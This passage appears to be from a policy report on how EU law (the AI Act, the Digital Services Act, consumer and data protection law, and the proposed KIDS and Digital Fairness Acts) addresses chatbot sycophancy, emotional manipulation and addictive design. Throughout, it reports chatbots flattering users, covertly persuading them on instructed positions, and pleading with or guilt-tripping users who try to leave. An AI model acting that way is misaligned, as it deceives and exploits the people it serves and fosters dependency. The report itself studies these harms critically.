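Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The same article requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form. For systems already on the market in August, the omnibus delayed the marking duty until 2 December.

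A chatbot that tells a confused user that it is human could breach Article 50. But few users are confused in this way, according to Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Luria told Karpas that people respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine. Cheng and colleagues' experiments likewise suggest that telling users a chatbot is an AI does little about sycophancy.

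The duty would not have revealed the covert persuasion in Velez and colleagues' study either. Participants knew they were using AI but not that it had been instructed to change their minds, and Article 50 contains no general duty to disclose such instructions.

The general-purpose AI code of practice goes further for the most powerful models. Published in July 2025, this voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess and reduce four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The manipulation section covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

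That description fits a covert political persuader with millions of users, but it poorly fits a chatbot pleading with a user not to leave. The code would not cover most companion apps anyway, because it applies to developers of very capable models. A developer could argue that accidental sycophancy was not strategic. But the code requires developers to assess a model before releasing it, and proper testing for manipulation might also reveal sycophancy.

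Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to support these duties by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their access to the market and fining their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Evaluation would make the Commission less dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

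### Whether the ban is too narrow

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that companion apps already violate Article 5 by design, but that the ban's wording makes it hard to enforce. Their main complaint is that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm in practice, though they accept that the text can cover it. The Commission's original proposal referred to "physical or psychological harm", and the final version replaced those words with a general term that includes both. The two groups argue that, by requiring significant harm, the Act in effect permits manipulation until it causes grave harm.

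They want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms in themselves, even without physical injury, and to impose stricter duties on the most immersive companions. They also want to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. At present, Article 5 gives an injured user no right to compensation, so the user would have to sue under another law.

The clinic supported its case by testing Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI over six weeks, with one invented vulnerable user for each. Replika had the strongest safeguards: it blocked sign-up by someone who gave an age under 18 and refused sexual conversations involving minors. The testers still thought its immersive design encouraged dependency. Character.AI and My AI let a rejected applicant try again with a higher age, and largely ignored later hints that the user might be younger. The results are better evidence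 of how safeguards worked than of psychological harm, because the test could show that a design encouraged dependency but not how often dependency occurred.

Defenders of the threshold usually argue that a broader ban would catch ordinary persuasion. Charities make donors feel guilty, advertisers create fear of missing out, and friends ask each other to stay for one more drink. The Act's preamble says that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Without the harm condition, regulators would have to separate acceptable emotional appeals from unacceptable ones case by case, with fines of up to 7% of turnover at stake. A cautious company might then remove useful features, such as a coach that reminds a smoker that he will regret the next cigarette.

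The persuasion experiments strengthen this defence in one respect. If lawmakers judged manipulation by how much it influences people, they would penalise the open conversation and ignore the covert one. They therefore need to judge the method used, which is difficult to define. But the defence is weaker against the specific demand about dependency, because a company can argue for a political position or advertise its premium plan without having its chatbot tell a lonely person that the chatbot will suffer if they log off.

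The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes suggests a narrower way to draft such a rule. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaches the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, even if it did not intend the system for that purpose. Nobody has to prove significant harm in each case. A similar rule could bar companion apps from pressuring users who say they are leaving, and an investigator could check compliance by repeating De Freitas's audit.

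Such a rule would not restrict persuasion or sycophancy. It would also need exceptions, because a chatbot may say "Before you go" to keep the user talking or to remind them to take their evening tablets. And if a user's goodbye suggests that they are about to kill themselves, the chatbot should not simply say goodbye.

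## ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the EU Digital Services Act

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only where a regulator can point to significant harm. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires companies that run very large online services to look for risks to their users and reduce them, even if nobody has proved that a particular person was harmed. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT by classifying it as a search engine. But many of the conversations in which flattery or dependency could do damage involve no search.

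### The designation

The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission announced three designations together in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Microsoft's Bing had 119 million and Google Search had 364 million.

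The 159.1 million figure counts people who used ChatGPT's search features and excludes those who only chat. Euronews (2025) reported the same limit on an earlier figure. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the latest figure, about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, which also excludes people who only chat.

Article 3(j) of the Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results in any format. The Commission's very short published reasoning, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, is that ChatGPT responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, takes this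 to mean that what a service does matters more than what its owner calls it. Other assistants that search the web could also be designated if they have enough users.

Some lawyers doubt that the definition fits. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the Act regulates intermediaries, which are supposed to be neutral towards other people's content. ChatGPT writes its own answers. But Google and Bing are still search engines, even though they also put AI-written summaries above their links. The words "in any format" give the Commission a reasonable basis for treating a written answer as a search result, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued six months before the decision.

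The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT an online platform, the category for social media and marketplaces. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this might have suited OpenAI. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's material. But it would also have brought in two of the Act's most relevant rules, on manipulative interfaces and on children, which apply only to platforms.

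OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. Press reports give the deadline as the end of December, while the Commission says "by January 2027". OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was preparing to meet the additional requirements (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

### Whether the duties extend to ordinary conversation

ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that it did so for 46% of queries. According to a Politico report that Stan summarises, asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Digital Services Act, but a discussion about whom to vote for may not. The UK's Online Safety Act draws a similar line between searches and private advice.

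It is not yet clear whether EU law draws the same line. The Commission designated "ChatGPT" without limiting the name to its search features. It had not published the decision itself by 3 September, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

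Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The main argument for including ordinary conversation, suggested in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), is that the chat function could be a related system even if only the search function is the regulated service. The European Commission used similar words when it announced that it would gain powers to investigate the functionalities behind the three services and "any related system".

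This argument is strongest for sycophancy. The same model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it searches, so training that makes it flatter users in one case will probably do so in the other. If OpenAI assessed how the model treats people who search, it would almost certainly learn something about how the model treats everyone else. The argument is weaker for features that have little to do with search, such as a voice mode that people use for company.

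OpenAI could reply that "related" means related to search, and that the Commission has limited designations to part of a service before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking functions but not for its private messaging. A personal conversation with ChatGPT is arguably closer to private messaging than to a web search.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search. They reason that it meets the same need because it was trained on much of the internet and can answer questions from what it retained. This is plausible for factual questions, such as what the capital of Mongolia is, but less so for requests for personal advice, such as whether to forgive a sister. It is also hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a search engine, which refers to searches of websites.

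### What OpenAI has to assess and reduce

Article 34 lists four groups of "systemic risks". The first is the spread of illegal content. The others are negative effects on fundamental rights, on elections and public security, and on interests that include public health, the protection of minors and people's "physical and mental well-being". In the text published by the Council of the EU, the effects can be actual or foreseeable, but the consequences for well-being must be serious.

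These duties avoid several of the problems with the UK Act. They cover adults as well as children, and risks from a service's design as well as from its content. The Digital Services Act's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addiction. A regulator would not have to find a harmful reply, because replies that are sensible individually could still add up to a risk.

The Act does not define "systemic", but the size of ChatGPT's audience makes even rare harms important. At a hypothetical rate of one in a thousand, about 159,000 of its 159.1 million search users would become seriously dependent on it. The assessment must consider how severe and how likely each risk is.

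OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by the date the duties begin to apply, and repeat it at least once a year. It must also carry out an assessment before it introduces any functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be difficult for generative AI, because models change quickly and companies have little guidance. For example, OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update of April 2025 an improvement to an existing model, and its tests did not indicate a critical impact. The company might have decided in good faith that the Act did not require a new assessment.

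Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company identifies. Examples include changing a service's design, testing and adapting its algorithms, strengthening internal checks, and introducing age verification or parental controls. After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. It could now list those tests as a measure under Article 35, and the Commission could ask whether they work. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require measures inside the app to protect users' well-being, including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk.

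The company still makes the first assessment of its own risks. It could define harm to mental well-being narrowly, to cover conversations about suicide or psychosis but not ordinary flattery. The Commission could object, but it would need evidence that flattery has serious consequences.

### Evidence on heavy chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. They assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

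The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in. The first version of the paper reported that voice had some benefits, which shrank at high levels of use. A revised version reports no significant effects from voice or type of conversation.

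The trial provides good evidence about voices and topics, which the researchers assigned at random, but much weaker evidence about heavy use, which participants chose for themselves. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but lonely people may also have talked to the chatbot more. The trial did not vary flattery, notifications or pleas to stay, and it had no group without a chatbot. The lack of an effect from the engaging voice is mildly reassuring, though many people who worry about their use probably talk to chatbots for far longer than the trial required.

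In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums in which users described their own chatbot use as addictive. Some users escaped into role-play, others relied on a chatbot as a friend or partner, and a third group could not stop asking questions because each answer led to another question. The researchers linked all three patterns to users getting exactly what they want with almost no effort.

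Posts like these can show what compulsive use feels like and which features people blame, but not how common it is, because people without a problem have little reason to post and nobody diagnosed the people who did. Users may also be wrong about the cause. Someone who blames a chatbot's constant availability might have stayed up just as late playing a video game.

Someone who compulsively asks ChatGPT about symptoms until 3am may be using its search function throughout, so OpenAI could not easily leave that person out of its assessment under the Act. Discussions of chatbot dependency usually focus instead on companionship, the use furthest from search.

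The experiments by De Freitas and by Ibrahim and colleagues varied a chatbot's design, but neither followed people long enough to observe an addiction. The best evidence would come from comparing two versions of the same product over several months, with users assigned at random. Companies already make this kind of comparison in A/B tests, though often over shorter periods.

### What audits and researchers could reveal

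The Act gives outsiders several ways to obtain such evidence. Under Article 40, the Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can demand the data they need to check whether OpenAI complies. Article 34 also requires OpenAI to keep the supporting documents for each risk assessment for at least three years and to hand them over on request. If these rules had applied to the April 2025 update, the Commission could have asked for the A/B test results and any record of the expert testers' doubts.

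Article 37 requires OpenAI to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, OpenAI has a month to adopt the auditors' recommendations or explain why it will not.

An audit could show whether OpenAI tested for sycophancy and acted on the results. It is less likely to show whether the remaining sycophancy was acceptable, because no legal standard defines an acceptable level. An auditor who accepted the company's own choice of test might miss weaknesses that a different test would expose. The public will probably have to wait until 2028 to read the first assessment, because the Act ties publication to the audit.

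Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect personal data. A team might ask for anonymised records that show whether people who received a more agreeable version of ChatGPT used it more at night six months later. Those records would be much better evidence about design than the trial or the Reddit posts.

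OpenAI could ask the regulator to amend such a request to protect trade secrets or security. It might also argue that records of ordinary conversations fall outside the designation. Early experience in Germany is not encouraging. By the end of 2025, the German regulator had received eight applications for researcher access, and applicants had withdrawn six, according to PPC Land.

Article 40(12) separately gives a wider range of researchers the right to access publicly available data. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider this an advantage of the designation. This access should help researchers study which websites ChatGPT cites, but it should not help them much to study dependency, because the relevant conversations are private.

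### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has already used Articles 34 and 35 against addictive design on social media. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks from infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often users opened it, and that its screen time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings.

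The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to change its basic design, for example by switching off infinite scroll after a while, introducing effective breaks and adapting its recommendations. The Commission did not have to show that any individual video was harmful.

On 10 July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Meta's Instagram and Facebook. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision. PPC Land's record of enforcement up to 31 August lists fines against X, Temu and AliExpress, but none against TikTok or Meta over addictive design.

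If the Commission's reasoning survives, much of it could apply to ChatGPT, because Articles 34 and 35 bind search engines as well as platforms.

| Feature or problem at TikTok | Chatbot equivalent | How well the reasoning carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Unprompted messages that invite the user back | Very well |
| Screen time tools that are easy to dismiss | Break reminders that a user can close with one tap | Very well |
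| Ignoring night-time use and frequent opening | Ignoring the same signs in chat records | Well, though some heavy use is for work |
| Infinite scroll and automatic playback | Replies that end with another question or offer | Partly, since the user still has to write back |
| Personalised recommendations | Memory, and replies that match the user's opinions | Partly, since personalisation also makes answers more useful |

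Sycophancy has no close equivalent in the table. A feed can show people what they like without telling them they are right. The Commission could treat flattery as a feature that increases use, but this would address only part of the problem, because a single flattering reply can persuade someone to cut off a brother after less than a minute of use.

An earlier TikTok case suggests that the Act can get a feature withdrawn when it is new and separate from the rest of a product. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks first. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme and made a binding commitment in August not to bring it back. A chatbot company that introduced rewards for daily conversation could face a similar case, but sycophancy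 would be harder to withdraw because it is not a separate feature.

The main proceedings have been slow, and the law sets no deadline. The Commission opened its cases against TikTok and Meta in February and May 2024, and each took about two years to reach preliminary findings. The Temu case, which concerned illegal products, took roughly two years from designation to a €200 million fine. At that pace, any fine against OpenAI would come in late 2028 or later, by which time the company might have replaced its models several times. But the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate before then.

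### Two rules that apply only to platforms

Article 25 looks at first like the best rule against manipulative chatbots. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it does not require significant harm. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including apps, so a chatbot that said "Please don't leave, I need you!" might well breach Article 25.

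But the prohibition in Article 25 applies only to "providers of online platforms", so it does not cover ChatGPT as a search engine. The omission is almost certainly deliberate, because the articles on risk, audits and data access name very large search engines as well. Even for platforms, Article 25 excludes practices that EU consumer law on unfair practices or data protection law already covers.

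Article 28 has the same limit. It requires platforms accessible to children to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and it bans showing them advertising based on profiling. PPC Land lists the advertising ban among the rules that follow from the three designations, but the text of the ban applies to Reddit and Roblox, not to a search engine.

The difference affects how children are protected. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on Article 28 that recommend switching off streaks, automatic playback and notifications for minors by default, and adding safeguards to chatbots built into platforms. The guidelines are not binding, but Snapchat has to take them into account for its chatbot, My AI. OpenAI has no equivalent duty under Article 28 towards a 14-year-old who uses ChatGPT as a search engine, though it must still assess risks to minors under Article 34.

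Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the part of ChatGPT that hosts custom GPTs is an online platform, which would get around the limit. Custom GPTs are versions of the chatbot that paying users can create and publish for others to use. Lorente and Gardhouse reason that OpenAI stores these at a user's request and makes them available to the public. Articles 25 and 28 do not depend on having 45 million users, so they could apply to custom GPTs without another designation. The Commission has not adopted this argument. If it did, a custom GPT that pleaded with users to stay might break the rules, while ordinary ChatGPT could use the same words without breaching Article 25.

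### Smaller companion apps

According to Pinsent Masons, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, so none of the companion apps in De Freitas's audit is in it. Under these provisions, companies do not have to assess systemic risks, pay for an audit or give researchers data if their service stays below 45 million users. This exempts the owner of PolyBuzz, which had the highest rate of manipulative farewells among those apps.

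An app that neither searches the web nor lets users publish anything may be outside the Digital Services Act, because it is not obviously an intermediary. The case for excluding apps with public characters made by users, such as Character.AI, is weaker. They would be online platforms under the reasoning about custom GPTs, and Articles 25 and 28 would then apply unless the company had fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million.

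The threshold has a sensible basis, since annual audits and risk assessments are expensive and a fault in ChatGPT can affect far more people than a fault in a small app. But audience size is a poor guide to the danger for each user. A companion app with 500,000 users may have a larger number of severely dependent users than a general assistant with several million, because people go to companion apps for a relationship.

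### How far the Act deals with each feature

The Digital Services Act is more promising than the UK's Online Safety Act for addressing sycophancy, but it sets no limit on flattery. OpenAI would have to consider the risk if the model that holds ordinary conversations counts as a related system and if the consequences for well-being are serious. The woman who asked ChatGPT about her brother in April 2025 would have benefited most from a proper test of the update before its release. The Act makes such a test more likely and would let a regulator see the results, but it doesn't guarantee one, because OpenAI might not have regarded the update as critical.

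The search engine label matters most for manipulation, because it puts ChatGPT outside Article 25. The duty to assess risks fills part of the gap, particularly in politics. If a chatbot secretly argued for one side in an election, Article 34 would require its provider to consider the foreseeable effects on the vote, even if no individual voter suffered significant harm. A lonely user whose chatbot makes them feel guilty for leaving has less protection, because a regulator would have to present the guilt as part of a serious risk to well-being across the service.

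Addictive design has the firmest basis in the Act. The preamble mentions it, the Commission has brought cases over it, and notifications and weak break reminders work in much the same way on a chatbot as on a social network. The first report on systemic risks under the Act also named the addictive nature of social media use as a threat to mental well-being, according to a notice from the Polish communications regulator UKE (*First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*). A final decision against TikTok or Meta would strengthen a case against ChatGPT considerably, and a successful appeal could weaken it. Neither outcome would bring PolyBuzz or Talkie into the Act's strictest tier, so their users would have to rely on other laws, including the rules on addictive features that the EU is now considering.

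## EU consumer and data protection law, and the two proposals of autumn 2026

EU consumer law and data protection law protect adults and apply to companies of any size, so they cover PolyBuzz and Talkie as well as ChatGPT. Legislators wrote both before companion chatbots became popular. In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that deal more directly with how digital products affect people: the EU KIDS Act, for minors, and the Digital Fairness Act, for all consumers.

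### What counts as an unfair practice

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the source of the UK rules that might help the widower when he tries to cancel. Like those rules, it bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change the average consumer's "transactional decisions". It also has a general ban on practices that fall short of professional standards of care and are likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, and a blacklist of practices that are unfair whatever their effect.

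EU consumer law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed and makes rational choices. BEUC and SciencesPo's law clinic object that this standard overlooks the imbalance of power between a platform and its users. A separate test for vulnerable groups covers infirmity, age and credulity, but not grief or loneliness. The Commission's 2021 guidance is more flexible and accepts that a person can be vulnerable in one situation and not in another. That would help a grieving widower, but the guidance does not bind courts.

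Advertising is the easiest thing to challenge under these rules. Character.AI used to promote "AI that feels alive", and BEUC and the clinic argue that such claims may mislead people by attributing human qualities to software. Character.AI has since toned down its marketing, but Replika was still advertised as "the AI companion who cares" when the clinic tested it in the winter of 2025–26. A company could argue that the average consumer does not take such slogans literally, but that argument is weaker for a character that poses as a therapist, because the blacklist includes false claims that a product can cure illness.

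### Whether staying in a conversation is a transactional decision

A chatbot's plea for the user to keep talking is harder to challenge than an advertisement, because staying in a conversation is not obviously a transactional decision. The court ruling counted entering a shop as such a decision, and the Commission's 2021 guidance adds continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. By the guidance's reasoning, staying in a conversation should count too.

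The guidance makes most sense for a free app with advertisements, since every extra minute of use earns the company money. It is less convincing if the widower has already paid for a year, although he is probably more likely to renew if he talks to his companion until 2am every night. No court appears to have decided the point for a chatbot.

A regulator would also have to show that the plea was likely to change the average consumer's decision. De Freitas's experiments offer some support, because manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye. Esposito and Ferreira argue in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2025) that the directive should already prohibit addictive interfaces, either as undue influence or under the general clause. Undue influence requires a position of power over the consumer, which an app arguably has over somebody who confides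 in it every night but hardly over a new user.

If courts accepted these arguments, the directive would be easier to use than the AI Act's ban against a manipulative farewell, because the directive does not require significant harm. It still would not help the woman who asked ChatGPT about her brother, because her decision, though far more important than a subscription, had nothing to do with buying or using a product.

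The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found that the rules were not clear or effective enough on designs that induce digital addiction, according to the law firm Freshfields.

### The Italian fine for Replika

Data protection law has produced one of the few European penalties against a companion chatbot. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. In May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka.

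According to BEUC and the clinic, the authority fined Luka because it had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, such as their consent or its own legitimate interests, and because its privacy policy and age checks were inadequate. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka handled personal data when training the model behind Replika.

A company can correct all three failings by choosing a legal basis, rewriting the policy and installing a better age check, without changing how its chatbot behaves towards adult users. When the clinic tested Replika seven months after the fine, the age check worked, but the testers still thought the chatbot's design encouraged dependency.

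The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could in principle go further, because it requires consent to be informed and freely given. BEUC and the clinic doubt that a distressed person can validly consent while a chatbot is pressuring them. If a regulator agreed, the company might have to stop using the intimate details that make a companion seem to know its user. This would limit the use of data but not how the chatbot talks, so a chatbot that remembered nothing could still flatter its user and object whenever they tried to end the conversation.

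In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. Four months later, the Commission proposed rules that would create one for children.

### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The Commission published the EU KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681, on 17 September 2026. Most of the publicity was about social media. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Act would bar children under 13 from having accounts and allow those aged 13 and 14 only "mini accounts", run through their parents' accounts and limited to an hour a day.

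The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* applies these age limits to social networks and video-sharing platforms. It treats chatbots differently. A 14-year-old who had used up her hour on a video app could apparently keep talking to an AI companion, although the company would have to design the companion more carefully. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* describes an earlier, stricter proposal from its members, which would set a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions unless parents gave permission.

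Article 14 contains the main duties for chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This duty applies to the relationship a chatbot simulates and does not depend on any single reply being harmful. Unlike under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, a regulator would not have to prove significant harm.

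Providers would also have to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it and monitor it afterwards. Social networks, video platforms and games could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and they would have to let users opt out easily. Snapchat would probably have to change My AI, which the clinic found switched on by default and pinned to the top of the chat list.

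The proposal applies the same duties to companions and "general conversational chatbots", which avoids an argument over whether ChatGPT is a companion. It would also close a gap in the Digital Services Act, whose rule on protecting minors does not cover ChatGPT as a search engine.

There is good reason to include general chatbots, because a law limited to dedicated companions would miss many conversations in which children confide in AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Among users of that age, 14% said they confided in these tools. The survey does not show how many of them became dependent.

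### Where attachment becomes dependency

According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14 is narrower and would allow a chatbot to be warm and to comfort a child, as long as it did not simulate a relationship in a way likely to create dependency.

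A chatbot that acted hurt when a 12-year-old logged off, or told her that nobody else understood her, would probably breach the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot that never uses the word "friend" but can feel like one because its answers are consistently kind and agreeable. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly mention training, where much of this behaviour comes from. That gap may be small, since the rule covers "system behaviors" and a company whose model had learned to be clingy would have to stop it, by retraining if necessary. The larger gap is sycophancy that has little to do with a relationship. A chatbot that tells every student their essay is superb, in the tone of a polite assistant, would probably comply with the rule.

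A company would find it hard to assess this risk before release, since dependency can take months to develop. Monitoring real use afterwards would provide better evidence, but the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from the duty to do this. In EU law a small enterprise can have up to 49 staff, so an exempt company could run a companion app with hundreds of thousands of young users.

In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomes the common rules for companions and general chatbots. It says existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful responses in a crisis. It also wants clearer definitions and independent verification. Without that verification, a company would largely decide for itself whether its product was likely to create dependency.

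### Memory as a danger and as a safeguard

Article 14 would also bar chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of it, in later ones. According to the proposal's preamble, persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information about a child and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory can also make a companion chatbot seem like someone who knows the child, and the child may then find it harder to stop using it.

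Roeingh objects that forgetting can be dangerous. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday night that she has thought about killing herself, and on Tuesday says only that she would like to be left alone. A chatbot that has forgotten Monday's conversation might wish her a restful evening instead of recognising that she may be in danger.

The proposal allows for this with an exception for memory needed for safety. A company could keep a short note that the girl had disclosed suicidal thoughts, separate from the memory that lets the chatbot ask after her friends by name. The note would prompt the chatbot to respond carefully and direct her to human help, without making it seem more like a friend.

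A gradual decline is harder to handle. Another child might mention skipping lunch, then giving up football a fortnight later, then sleeping badly. No single remark would justify a safety note, and to detect the pattern the system would have to keep and compare ordinary conversations, which the rule restricts. An exception that let companies keep everything in case it later proved relevant would remove most of the restriction, but one limited to explicit disclosures would leave chatbots unable to detect the slow deterioration that a parent or teacher might notice.

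A separate system could perhaps analyse past conversations and alert the chatbot only when it found something serious. The chatbot would not otherwise draw on those conversations in its friendship with the child, but the company would still hold a detailed record of the child's private life. Whether this is acceptable probably depends on how well the system detects danger and how often it raises false alarms.

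The limit may also do less to prevent dependency than it seems to. The fear-of-missing-out message in De Freitas's experiments worked after only five minutes of conversation, so it needed no memory of earlier conversations. A company might also argue that a chat thread left open for six months is one conversation. And the limit would hinder ordinary use, since a homework assistant could not, by default, remember that a pupil struggles with fractions.

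### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Act would also add nearly twenty obligations.

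National authorities enforce the current directive. The change to a regulation would make enforcement by the Commission possible, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Under the Act and an accompanying reform of cross-border enforcement, the Commission could investigate the most widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

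Article 10 would prohibit any business from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but that rule covers only online platforms, while Article 10 would apply to ChatGPT and the smallest companion app alike. An accompanying blacklist would name deceptive designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new Act.

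The Act also deals with addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Commission's two autumn proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. The Digital Services Act mentions behavioural addiction only in its preamble, which can guide how courts read the law but creates no duty by itself.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the main remedy is an off switch for addictive features. Stanciuc describes the Act's ban on loot boxes (paid game prizes with random contents) as a protection for minors but mentions no age limit for the switch, so adults could presumably use it too.

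A switch would let people who like the features keep them, but it would depend on users recognising a problem and acting on it. It would also be less useful if the choice were easy to reverse. A man who turned off his companion's evening messages at lunchtime might turn them back on at midnight, when he most wanted company. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the European Digital Rights network of campaign groups, welcomes the Act's new prohibitions but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Turning the features off by default would meet much of that objection.

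A switch, like the UK's power to restrict particular features, would suit notifications and daily streaks much better than sycophancy. A company could offer a "less agreeable" setting, but the people who most needed it would probably be least likely to choose it.

### Whether the rules cover what a chatbot says

Most discussion of manipulative interfaces concerns buttons, menus and countdown timers. A chatbot may make leaving harder with a sentence, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", much as a website does by hiding its "unsubscribe" button. The Act's usefulness against manipulative chatbots could depend on whether Article 10 covers such sentences.

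Conversation can be seen as part of a chatbot's interface because people operate the chatbot through it. Someone who types "goodnight" is using the interface to leave, much like clicking the cross in the corner of a window. If the chatbot replies with a false claim to be hurt, the company is arguably "operating" the interface in a manipulative way. The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, and applying the same definition here would support this reading.

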